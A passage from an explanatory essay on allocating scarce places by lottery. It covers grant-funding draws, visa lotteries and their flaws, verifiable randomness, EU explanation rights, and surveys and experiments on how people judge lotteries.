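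When Heyard and colleagues wrote their paper, the SNSF had received no reactions to the draws from applicants, favourable or unfavourable. Some panel members had reservations at first but became more accepting, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. But the panels had used the draw for only eight of 134 applications, so few applicants had reason to complain.

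### New Zealand: asking the applicants

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each and support unusual ideas at an early stage. Three experts read each anonymous application and vote on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. Applications with at least two yes votes get a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds them in the order of those numbers until the money runs out.

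Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed everyone who had applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019. Of the 325 applicants, 126 (39%) replied. Random selection for these grants was acceptable to 63% of respondents and unacceptable to 25%, and the rest were unsure. For other kinds of grant, 40% found it acceptable and 37% did not.

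The answers varied a great deal with how people had fared. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results.

| Result | Replied | Accepted the draw for Explorer Grants | Accepted draws for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the draw | 23 of 38 | 18 (78%) | 13 (57%) |
| Lost the draw | 5 of 14 | 3 (60%) | 0 |
| Rejected by the experts | 48 of 199 | 21 (44%) | 12 (25%) |
| Not yet known (2019) | 50 of 74 | 37 (74%) | 25 (50%) |

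Most of the unsuccessful applicants in this survey never reached the draw because experts had rejected their applications, and they may have disliked the whole scheme for that reason. Only five people who had lost the draw itself replied. None of them wanted draws for other grants, but five replies are too few to show what people who lose a draw generally think.

The draw also produced only 30 losers over seven years, against 56 winners, so an application that got past the experts had about a 65% chance of a grant. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for every application that passed.

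Winners were also much more likely to reply than applicants the experts had rejected. If everyone who applied before 2019 had replied, and those who didn't reply had felt the same as those who did with the same application result, support in that group would have been about 50% instead of 55%. The council ran the survey itself, which may have made some applicants answer more politely.

Several respondents accepted the draw only if the applications in it were of equal merit, and ten suggested that other schemes should fund outstanding applications outright and draw among the rest, roughly as the SNSF does. But in an earlier survey of Australian researchers, only 43% said they would accept a draw if a panel had rated their proposal "possibly fund".

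### Britain and Germany: who applies

The British Academy has drawn lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reported that applications had risen from about 600 a round to over 1,100 and that the trial would continue until 2028. About 60% of applications passed the quality threshold.

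Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, tested whether the draw had changed who applied by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes before and after 2022. They found that the draw brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison makes it less likely that the rise was just part of a general trend.

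The Academy's own figures suggest that most of the change in who won came from this change in who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners, so their share of winners stayed two percentage points below their share of applicants. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) are more consistent with an effect of the draw itself. Non-white researchers rose from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners, which narrowed the gap from six percentage points to one.

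More applicants also mean worse odds. In 2025–26 the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% again passed the threshold, those in the draw had about a one-in-three chance. The Academy had also hoped to reduce reviewing work, but its experts now check nearly twice as many applications, though each check may be quicker. In New Zealand, 75% of applicants said the prospect of a draw did not change how long they spent on their applications.

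A German foundation tried to reduce the work of reviewing by holding the draw first. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines the foundation's Freiraum programme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 the programme received 5,792 eligible outlines, each no longer than a few paragraphs. The foundation drew 500 by lot, invited those applicants to write full proposals, and had experts choose 152 to fund. The researchers estimated that this cost 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone who would have written one.

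Women made up 47% of the winners in 2024, compared with 38% in 2022. But in 2022 the foundation reviewed proposals on a first-come, first-served basis, so the rise may show only that women do better in a draw than in a system that favors early applicants.

Applicants were almost evenly split, with 49.6% preferring the lottery-first method and 47.8% a conventional one. Large majorities thought the lottery-first method involved less work but expected it to fund worse projects. Only 35% thought it was fairer, so some people preferred it for other reasons, presumably because it spared them weeks of writing. A rise in applications, in Germany or Britain, may therefore be poor evidence that applicants think a lottery is fair.

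### Trust, stigma and a widening band

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports a concern that giving peer review less weight could reduce public trust in research funding. One reply is that review already depends on luck and a draw only makes this explicit. Heyard and colleagues quote Fang and Casadevall, who called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Even if that is true, saying so might damage trust if the public had supposed that experts could tell which proposals were better. The surveys in New Zealand and Germany covered grant applicants, so they don't measure what taxpayers think.

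A second worry is that colleagues will look down on somebody who won by luck. This is a greater risk with the Swiss method than with the British one. The SNSF's letters inform both winners and losers if a draw decided the result, which marks those winners as borderline. At the British Academy, every winner has passed the same test and won the same draw, so nobody stands out.

The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that the draw had made rejection easier to accept, because researchers could tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and then been unlucky. His evidence was anecdotal and concerned unsuccessful applicants. A reader replied that the scheme made "a mockery of the hard work" of applicants.

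Between 2013 and 2021, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury pick some projects and drew others by lot from proposals that had passed a scientific check. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, the two groups did not differ in standard measures such as publications and patent applications. A university committee would therefore have little evidence for discounting a grant won by lot, though these measures may miss the rare breakthroughs the scheme was looking for.

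The third objection is that panels will get used to the draw and stop making hard choices, as Coons feared that judges would. There is no sign of this so far in the Swiss record, where lots have decided only a small share of cases. They decided 6% of fellowship applications in the pilot and 3% of proposals (nine of 278) in the March 2021 round of project grants. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* later put the share for project applications at 4.5%. The schemes differ, so these figures don't form a trend.

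Pressure to widen the band may instead come from applicants. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that as applicants for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships took up AI writing tools, the share of proposals scoring below the 70% quality threshold fell from about 20% to about 5%. Bulla and Mikula argue that a well-written proposal is no longer a sign of good science and that funders should consider lotteries. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* also reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2025.

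A wider band is justified if reviewers really can't tell more of the proposals apart, but a funder that widens it too readily will throw away information. Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, using later citations as a rough measure of quality. For all four numbers of extra places that Wang tried, accepting the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have done better than drawing from all of them, so the scores still carried some information below the acceptance line. The test doesn't count against a narrow draw, because it mixed papers that had just missed acceptance with much weaker ones.

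### Scientists as applicants

Researchers review one another's work, so they know from experience how much depends on who reads a proposal. One New Zealand applicant thought a draw was no less fair than losing a great project to a reviewer's minor objection. Most applicants for job training have never seen two AI models disagree about the same application, so they may find it harder to believe that their scores are so unreliable.

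Scientists can usually apply again. New Zealand lets them do so every year. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* allows only one resubmission of a failed proposal and now makes the applicant sit out a round first, though applicants can submit a new proposal without waiting. But an unemployed person who loses a draw for this spring's course may not be able to wait for the next one.

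Peer review also gives applicants a fair hearing, which a model's score may not. People who understand the subject have read the proposal, and in Switzerland the applicant can read their anonymous reports afterwards. The complaint Elster attributes to losers, that nobody gave them a fair hearing, therefore doesn't apply to a scientist who loses the SNSF's draw.

The grant schemes also differ from the training programme in what losing applicants find out. New Zealand's experts only vote yes or no, so nobody who loses the draw there has outranked a winner. The SNSF ranks proposals but generally tells applicants only which fifth of the list they were in, so a medical researcher ranked sixth could lose to one ranked ninth and never know. The applicant ranked 22nd for the training programme might well learn that the one ranked 38th got the place. None of these grant schemes shows how scientists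 would react to that news, let alone job-seekers.

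## Whether the draw can be trusted, and what the loser is owed

A scientist who loses New Zealand's grant draw has to take the council's word that the numbers in its spreadsheet were random. That is usually a safe assumption, but the US State Department made it in 2011 about a visa lottery with almost 15 million entries, and its software turned out not to have selected the winners at random.

### A visa draw in order of arrival

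The Diversity Visa programme takes entries online for about a month. A computer numbers the entries as they arrive and is then supposed to put each region's numbers into random order. The State Department selects about 100,000 winners from the top of these lists, and the winners compete for up to 50,000 visas.

For years the department had shuffled the entries with an ordinary commercial statistics program. In November 2010 managers asked a contractor to write a new one, according to *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* by Geisel (2011), the department's deputy inspector general. The new program took entries in the order the database had stored them, without shuffling them, so 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2% won because the database had put some late entries into gaps on its hard drives, according to the federal appeals court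 ruling *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012). The program had passed the contractor's only two tests, which checked whether each region got its quota and whether the total number of winners was right.

The State Department posted the results of the 2012 Diversity Visa lottery on 1 May 2011. It closed the website four days later, after people complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the same two days. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the department declared the results void and promised a new draw from the original entries. There was about one winner for every 150 entries, so only about 150 of the 22,000 could expect to win again.

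Ilya Smirnov sued on behalf of the 22,000 to make the department honour the first results. The trial court dismissed the case, and the next day the department announced the new results, in which most of the people suing had not won. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal a year later. The law required a random order, so the first results were unlawful and gave nobody any rights. The judges thought the department had been negligent at most, which was not enough to bind it to its mistake. They added that taking visas from the second set of winners would be at least as unfair as denying them to the first.

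The first winners had a better argument in ethics than in law. Nobody could have foreseen that applying in the first two days would decide who won, so Elster might count the result as a draw. But order of arrival, like breaking ties by application number, favours people who hear about the lottery early. The program also picked several members of the same families, who had presumably applied together. And the department had promised everyone an equal chance whatever day they applied.

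The government let the numbers from the flawed 1969 draft draw stand, but it could rerun the 2011 visa lottery because nobody had yet received a visa. The fault in the 2011 draw was crude enough for winners to discover it by comparing dates. If the program had given early applicants only slightly better odds, outsiders would probably never have noticed.

### Several entries for one worker

A random draw can still be unfair if some people can enter it more often than others. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for specialized jobs. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Demand has exceeded supply for more than a decade, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a draw. From 2020 an employer could register a worker online for $10. Because USCIS drew from the registrations, a worker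 registered by two employers had two chances.

USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Registration Update* shows that registrations for people with more than one rose from 10% of the eligible total for the 2021 fiscal year to 54% for 2024, or 408,891 of 758,994. In 2024 a single registration had about a 25% chance of selection, so a worker registered by five employers had about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being selected at least once. This was legal if all five jobs were genuine, but SHRM, an association for human resources managers, reported serious concern that some companies were working together to enter the same people repeatedly.

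In 2024 USCIS began to draw people instead of registrations, so extra employers no longer improved a worker's odds. The average number of registrations per person fell from 1.70 to 1.06, according to the law firm Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations*. The random selection had already worked as intended, so officials only had to change what was being drawn.

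### From equal chances to wage levels

The equal draw lasted two more years. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced it with a weighted lottery from 27 February 2026. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area, and a worker now gets one to four entries, depending on the highest level the offered salary reaches. TRAC, a research group that analyses federal data, sets out the government's estimates of the effect in *Fundamental Changes to H-1B Visas* (2026).

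| Wage level | Entries | Chance in the equal draw | Estimated chance in the weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry) | 1 | 29.6% | 15.3% |
| II (qualified) | 2 | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| III (experienced) | 3 | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| IV (fully competent) | 4 | 29.6% | 61.2% |

These estimates are exactly proportional to the number of entries, which can't be quite right because winners drop out of the draw, as in Jain and colleagues' lottery. Entrants at the top level should have a slightly lower chance than the table shows, and those at the bottom a slightly higher one.

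In January 2021 the government issued a rule that would have replaced the draw with a ranking by wage level, taking workers from the top. A court struck it down that September because the government had issued it improperly, but the court did not rule on the ranking itself. The Department of Homeland Security still calls ranking reasonable, but it now prefers a weighted lottery because ranking would have left little or no chance for entry-level workers, some of whom may be highly skilled. Broome's theory leads to the same rule, but his reason is that weaker claimants are owed a chance, whereas the department's is that wage level sometimes fails to identify skilled workers. This is one of the few cases in which a government had a ranking ready to use and chose a weighted lottery instead.

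The government argued that the equal draw for H-1B visas did nothing to bring in the highly skilled workers Congress had wanted, and let companies fill the programme with cheap labour. Several commenters on the proposal had top-level salaries and had lost the equal draw year after year. Opponents mostly attacked the weights. Forum Together's *H1B Weighted Selection Process* (2026) argues that the weights disadvantage recent international graduates, who usually start in entry-level jobs. The government estimates that the rule will significantly affect 5,193 small employers, about 30% of those that use the draw.

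Wage levels are also an odd measure of skill, because they compare people only with others in the same job and area. In TRAC's example, a software developer reaches level IV with $80,122 in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, but needs $264,514 in San Jose, California. A developer earning $250,000 in San Jose therefore gets at most three entries, while one earning a third of that in Hattiesburg gets four. The government replies that this is deliberate, because it cancels out regional differences in pay. But comparing wages locally also gives employers a reason to move jobs to lower-wage areas before they register.

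Only partial results of the first weighted draw, in March 2026, are public. Registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, and 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest wage level, according to the law firm Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*. The odds of selection at that level can't be calculated, because USCIS has not said how many people registered at each level. It also has not published the overall selection rate, according to the National Law Review. If it selected about as many registrations as in the first round two years earlier, more than half succeeded, and even entry-level workers may have had better odds than the estimated 15%. The weighting may have discouraged some employers from registering, but a separate $100,000 charge for workers hired from abroad may have done so too.

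The weighted draw remains in force. A congressional research report of 14 October lists it among the changes already made, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), while litigation has temporarily blocked the $100,000 charge. Nobody had sued over the weights by the time of the first draw. The National Law Review sets out one possible argument against them, that the immigration statute requires random selection. The statute actually requires officials to issue visas in the order employers file for them, and the government says this doesn't specify what to do when too many file at once. The odds may soon change without any change to the draw. A Labor Department rule that would raise all four wage levels had reached its final review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026), so a salary that now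 qualifies for three entries might qualify for only two.

### How outsiders could check

H-1B applicants can't check the draw, and neither could Diversity Visa applicants. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the Diversity Visa lottery to show how to fix this. The method relies on a cryptographic commitment, in which a standard formula turns a file into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. An agency can publish the fingerprint today and the file next week, and anyone can then confirm that the file hasn't changed.

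Suppose a city has one training place and five applicants, with tickets weighted by score.

| Applicant | Tickets | Ticket numbers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 30% |
| Bea | 2 | 3, 4 | 20% |
| Chen | 2 | 5, 6 | 20% |
| Dora | 2 | 7, 8 | 20% |
| Eli | 1 | 9 | 10% |

1. The city picks a secret number, the seed, which here is 4,718,263. It publishes one fingerprint of a file that contains the table, the seed and the rule for choosing the winner.
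2. The rule names a source of public randomness that nobody can yet know, such as the five-digit number that the state lottery will draw the following evening.
3. The state lottery draws 90,352.
4. The city reveals the file. Anyone can check it against the fingerprint and apply the rule, which is to add the two numbers, divide by the number of tickets and take the remainder. The sum is 4,808,615, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, so Chen wins.

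If the city used only its own seed, an official could try one seed after another until a friend won, and then publish that seed's fingerprint. The public number prevents this because it arrives after the city has committed to a seed. The seed protects the draw from anyone able to rig or predict the state lottery. As with Tukey's two coins, the result is fair if either source is fair and neither depends on the other. A real seed would need to be far longer than seven digits, since a computer could quickly try every seven-digit number and find the one that matches the fingerprint. The city would also have to say beforehand what happens if the seed isn't revealed, or an official who disliked the result could claim to have lost it.

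Few applicants would want the city to publish their scores. Kroll and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an agency prove it applied the committed rule to the committed data without revealing the data. Each applicant could still check their own entry.

All this proves that the city fixed its list and rule in advance and followed them, but not that the rule was good. If the State Department had committed to its faulty program in 2011, anyone who reran the program would have got the same faulty list of winners. Publishing the program would have helped more, because a programmer could have run it with several seeds and seen that the winners never changed.

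A verifiable draw also cannot show that Amir deserved three tickets and Eli one. A biased model would produce a biased table, and the city could still prove that it had drawn from that table correctly. Checking the scores requires different evidence, such as how earlier applicants with similar scores fared.

### New York's lottery numbers

New York City admits pupils to its schools by deferred acceptance, as Amsterdam does, and uses a random number to order applicants who are tied on a school's other criteria. The number has 32 characters, each a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f, and a lower number is better. Parents at first had to ask officials for it, but the city later displayed it on the admissions website.

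Most parents could not interpret their lottery numbers. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, explained how to read them and organized a survey in which families pooled their numbers and results. She reports in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) that the city had given families little information about the system, and that some of it was wrong. Each lottery number is written in base 16, and the first two characters are enough to estimate where an applicant stands. If a number starts with "a3", the a stands for 10, and 10 × 16 + 3 = 163. Of the 256 possible pairs, 163 come before "a3", so about 64% of applicants should have a better number.

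Families could also compare results to estimate how good a number each school had required, so that a child with a poor number could waste fewer choices on schools that were out of reach. But this was a weak check on the city, because a family couldn't tell from its own number how the city had generated it, or whether officials had given somebody else a better one. A survey of volunteers might reveal a gross error, such as a school that admitted children with bad numbers ahead of others with the same priority and good numbers, but it could not rule out a few favours. To rule those out, the city would have had to commit to the numbers in advance and add public randomness, as Kroll and colleagues proposed.

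Knowing their lottery numbers also helped families see other problems with admissions. Selective high schools sorted applicants into broad groups by their marks and used the numbers to order each group. In 2022 the top group was so large that pupils with excellent marks lost places to others with lower marks. Many parents objected to how broad the group was, and proof that the numbers were random would not have answered their complaint. That autumn the city narrowed the group but kept the draw within it.

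### Explaining a loss under European law

European Union law gives people some right to an explanation when an automated decision goes against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. It must also provide safeguards. When the decision rests on contract or consent, these include the chance to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

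A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

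A letter saying only "You lost a weighted draw" would almost certainly fail this test, since it doesn't explain where the weight came from. A longer letter might pass if it told the 22nd applicant for the training programme what the model had predicted, which facts mattered most, that 21 people were too close to rank, and that each had a 29% chance of one of six places. It could also give the score that would have secured a place without a draw. The court's case didn't involve chance, so this is only a prediction of how the test would apply. But the ruling doesn't require the city to give any reason beyond the draw for why the 38th applicant beat the 22nd.

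The EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a more specific right. Somebody harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output can ask the organization that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems for recruitment and for admission to vocational training, so it would probably cover the city's model. The draw would be one of the main elements of the decision, even though a random-number generator is not AI.

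Under the Act, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, however, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for systems on this list to 2 December 2027. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules include the ones that determine which systems count as high-risk. An applicant refused in December 2026 might therefore have trouble relying on the right. In the meantime, the GDPR applies, provided that no human made a real decision in the case.

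### What an appeal could change

A reviewer can correct a wrong score, but deciding what should then happen to the draw is harder. Suppose Bea shows that the city overlooked a qualification and should have given her three tickets. There are now 11 tickets, and the same two random numbers leave a remainder of 9 instead of 5. Bea now holds tickets 3 to 5, Chen 6 and 7, and Dora 8 and 9. Bea's successful appeal would take the place from Chen and give it to Dora, whose ticket count never changed.

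Drawing again would be no kinder to Chen, who did nothing wrong and may already have turned down a job. The D.C. Circuit had the same concern about the second set of visa winners. A better remedy would be to give Bea the chance she missed. She had a 20% chance and should have had 3 in 11, or about 27%. A separate draw with a 1 in 11 chance of an extra place would bring her total to exactly 3 in 11 (0.20 + 0.80 × 1/11 ≈ 0.27). The city would need to hold back a few places for these draws. Applicants who prove that they were right may find a 1 in 11 chance strange compensation, but under a fixed ranking Bea's extra points might not have won her a place.

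### Judges who tossed coins

American judges have been punished for using chance to decide cases. In 1982 Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York City, used a coin toss to decide whether a pickpocket would spend 20 or 30 days in jail. The state's judicial conduct commission later barred him from office. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed James Michael Shull, who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. The cases don't establish that a coin toss alone would cost a judge the job, because both men had done other things that counted against them. Friess had asked spectators in court to vote on whom to believe, and Shull had made a woman lower her trousers to show a wound.

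Elster might have defended Shull's coin toss, since a toss is quicker and less bitter than a hearing about Christmas visitation. Stone's argument could even justify Friess's toss, if there really was no reason to prefer 20 days in jail to 30. The courts objected that people who come before a judge are owed a judgment. Yet many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges give longer sentences than others, so chance already affects how long a pickpocket spends in jail. But random assignment happens before anyone has heard the case, and the assigned judge must still give reasons.

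The training programme reverses this order by holding the draw after the assessment. A city that skipped the assessment would be open to the same complaint as Friess. But the city can't divide six places among 21 people, whereas Friess was not short of anything and could have given the pickpocket 20 days without making anyone else serve 30. Shull could have split the day or alternated the years.

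## What surveys and experiments show about judgements of lotteries

People dislike leaving serious decisions to chance even when, unlike judges, they have no duty to give reasons. In surveys about scarce medical care, respondents usually rank lotteries at or near the bottom of the rules for allocating it. Experiments help explain why, because researchers can change one detail of a decision, such as who tosses the coin, and see whether people's answers change.

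### Kidneys, hospital beds and hips

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, surveyed 1,267 people online in German-speaking Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners (GPs), medical students and other health workers. The questionnaire described three shortages: 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people in a flu epidemic, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people. For each shortage, respondents rated nine allocation rules from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just).

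Lay people rated the same three rules worst every time: a lottery, priority for patients who paid towards their treatment, and priority for those who had served the community. GPs also considered a lottery very unfair. The table shows the results for kidneys, counting ratings of 5 to 7 as fair. It compares them with the views of Persad and colleagues, the ethicists whose 2009 article supplied most of the rules.

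| Rule for kidneys | Persad and colleagues | Lay people | GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | Reject | 83.8% fair | 74.5% fair |
| Longest wait first | Reject | 69.5% fair | Divided |
| Best prognosis first | Accept | No clear view | 79.7% fair |
| Youth, prognosis, then lots | Accept | No clear view | 72.6% fair |
| Lottery | Accept with other rules | Very unfair | Very unfair |

The lottery in Krütli and colleagues' questionnaire was a draw among all 500 patients, regardless of how ill they were or how likely to benefit. Krütli and colleagues found its rejection counterintuitive, since a lottery gives everybody an equal chance, but few of the arguments for lotteries support a draw of this kind. Persad and colleagues thought a lottery insufficient by itself because it ignores relevant differences between patients. Judging by these answers, the public and the ethicists disagree more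 about queues and priority for the sickest patients than about lotteries.

The GPs' approval of a rule that ends in drawing lots is more relevant to tie-break lotteries. When they had to name the single fairest rule for kidneys, they chose this one most often. Dutch doctors similarly supported an intensive care protocol with a draw as its last step. But the GPs couldn't approve of the age and prognosis steps while rejecting the draw, so some may have accepted the draw for the sake of the other steps.

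### A vaccine for half the nurses

People may think worse of a lottery if they have just read about treating the sickest patients first. *Lottery or Triage?* avoided this problem by showing each respondent only one rule. Between November 2020 and May 2021, it surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid vaccine. Half read that the clinic would put the nurses' names in a large container and draw 500. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents then rated how appropriate the method was, from 0 to 100.

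The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, but support for the lottery varied much more.

| Country | Lottery | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| India | 62 | 70 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| Chile | 21 | 51 |

The researchers suggest that Americans may be more tolerant of lotteries because they know them from immigration. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since Chile allocates school places by lottery and had the lowest score. French respondents answered about three years after their government abolished the university draw.

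The respondents also compared the lottery with an unusually good committee, described with no mention of errors or cases too close to call. The researchers accept that mentioning these might have narrowed the gap. A city with 21 borderline applicants has no such committee, and the respondents did not rate a lottery in that situation.

*Lottery or Triage?* also summarizes several other surveys, most of which found little support for lotteries. Grover and colleagues asked 515 people to rank eight principles for allocating scarce resources, and lotteries came last. Random selection also had the least support in a Korean survey, and respondents in Portugal considered lotteries the least fair method.

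Awad and colleagues found that people were more divided about how to allocate ventilators. They surveyed 4,000 people in representative samples from four countries and about 7,600 volunteers from 20 countries. Many wanted doctors to use every available criterion, while many others wanted them to use none and rely on a lottery or order of arrival. A middling average can therefore come from two opposed groups. In the vaccine survey, Americans' ratings of the lottery were spread fairly evenly across the scale, whereas in most countries the most common rating was near zero.

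The surveys found different relationships between political views and support for lotteries. In Switzerland, the odds of calling a lottery fair fell by about 10% with each step to the right on a political scale. Krütli and colleagues attributed this to the value the left places on equality. In the vaccine survey, people on the right gave the lottery an average of 50, while people on the left gave it 28. These averages pool all 14 countries, so they may partly reflect where the right-leaning respondents lived, but they are still evidence against a simple link between egalitarian politics and support for lotteries.

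None of the respondents in the Swiss or vaccine surveys had lost anything in the draws they rated. Among New Zealand's grant applicants, support for the draw depended heavily on how their own applications had fared. *Lottery or Triage?*, by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, examines whether people who miss out on the first doses of a vaccine refuse it when it becomes available to them. Refusal was 22% more likely among people whom a lottery had passed over than among those who did not know how the first doses had been allocated. It was even more common when the first doses had gone to high-risk people or to areas with more infections.

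That could mean people resent a lottery less than a ranking by need. But people who learn that the first doses went to those at high risk may also conclude that they themselves are safe enough without a vaccine. Refusal therefore doesn't clearly measure resentment, though it does suggest that people who lose out under the rule rated fairest don't always cooperate most.

### Equal reasons, but no coin

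Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked why people reject chance even when they see no better basis for a decision. Most of their participants were students at Dutch universities. In their main scenario, a car crash injures a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has one intensive care place. The man caused the crash, but he has more years ahead. One group of students judged whether the arguments for saving each were equally strong. Another group had to choose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin.

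In the first experiment, 59% of the judges called the arguments equal, but only 17% of those who had to choose would toss the coin. Keren and Teigen then repeated the comparison with other decisions. In one, two patients needed a kidney; one was younger and the other had a better chance of a successful transplant. In another, co-authors disagreed about whose name should come first on an article, and in a third, two friends couldn't decide how to spend an evening.

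| Decision | Called the reasons equal | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care place | 59% | 17% |
| Kidney | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

Keren and Teigen concluded that people accept chance less readily as the stakes rise, but their results only partly support this. They used nearly the same car crash as a comparison in three later experiments, where between 23% and 31% of participants chose the coin. Across all four experiments, 49 of 199 people (about 25%) chose it, not far below the 30% in the authorship dispute. Only the evening-out scenario produced clearly more support for the coin.

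So people may accept chance for trivial things and resist it for anything that matters, rather than resisting it more and more as the stakes rise. That would also explain why lay people in Switzerland disliked a lottery for hip replacements, which are not life-saving, as well as one for kidneys. A place on a training course would then matter enough for people to resist a draw. People also resist chance for some burdens. In a representative Swiss survey that Keren and Teigen cite, only 26% found a lottery acceptable for deciding where to put nuclear waste.

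Making the outcomes uncertain didn't make people more willing to toss a coin either. In one version of the car crash, the hospital had two intensive care units, a new one that gave a patient an 80% chance of survival and an old one that gave 40%. Losing the toss no longer meant certain death, but 29% chose the coin, almost the same as in the original version. This is discouraging for draws in allocation by prediction, where losing usually changes a person's chances instead of determining the outcome.

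Keren and Teigen explain the results by separating two kinds of fairness. A coin gives each patient the same chance, but people also want the decision to come from somebody who has weighed the reasons and can answer for it. In another experiment, unpublished at the time, a doctor tossed a coin to choose between two treatments that seemed equally good for a single cancer patient. People still objected, so unfairness between patients can't be the whole explanation.

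The paper's subtitle calls decisions by coin toss "inappropriate but fair", but participants were less convinced of the fairness than that suggests. When Keren and Teigen asked for the fairest way to decide the car crash case, 36% chose the coin. When other students rated the fairness of a coin toss from 0 to 10 without a comparison, the average was about 3. In an experiment that did not offer a reasoned decision as an option, students considered a coin fairer than other random methods, such as drawing a name blindly or picking a patient by room number.

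### Making the tie visible

If people reject a coin toss because they think a good reason might still turn up, they should accept it more readily when the claims are more nearly equal. Keren and Teigen tested this by replacing the man and the old woman with two middle-aged women and leaving out who was to blame for the crash. Making the patients equal made no difference to how acceptable students found a coin toss. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read only about the two women rated it 3.0 on average, and those who read only about the original pair rated it 3.3.

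But each student then read the other story. Those who read about the original pair first rated the coin 5.5 for the two women, while those who read about the two women first rated it only 1.7 for the original pair. So people became more tolerant of chance when claims were equal, but only after they had seen a case where claims differed.

A city explaining its draw might therefore benefit from describing the 19 clear winners alongside the 21 people it can't separate. But the comparison could backfire, because it also lowered the coin's rating for the patients who differed, and an applicant ranked 22nd may think they obviously differ from someone ranked 38th.

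More participants also chose the coin when the story stressed the deadlock. When both doctors were described as strong-minded and unwilling to give way, 48% chose it, compared with 23% in the ordinary version. When a third doctor asked whether anybody had a better idea, 40% did. In both cases, more than half the participants still preferred to pick a patient, although most of those who judged the arguments had called them equal.

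The wording had an even larger effect than the deadlock. Keren and Teigen described the third option to different groups as tossing a coin, using a random device, or giving both victims an equal chance. Support was 30% for the coin, 67% for the random device and 78% for the equal chance. They conclude that people approve of equal chances in principle but dislike using a lottery in practice. Some who chose "equal chance" may not have imagined a draw, since the phrase could also mean that the doctors should try equally hard to save both victims. But "random device" is harder to misread, and it still got more than twice as much support as the coin.

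With about 40 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large enough to justify caution about single polls, including those on German conscription and French universities. The vaccine survey described names shuffled in a container, which is about as concrete as a coin toss, so a vaguer description might have raised the lottery's score. A city could win more support for its draw by calling it an equal chance, but applicants would still see the names being drawn.

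### Who tosses the coin

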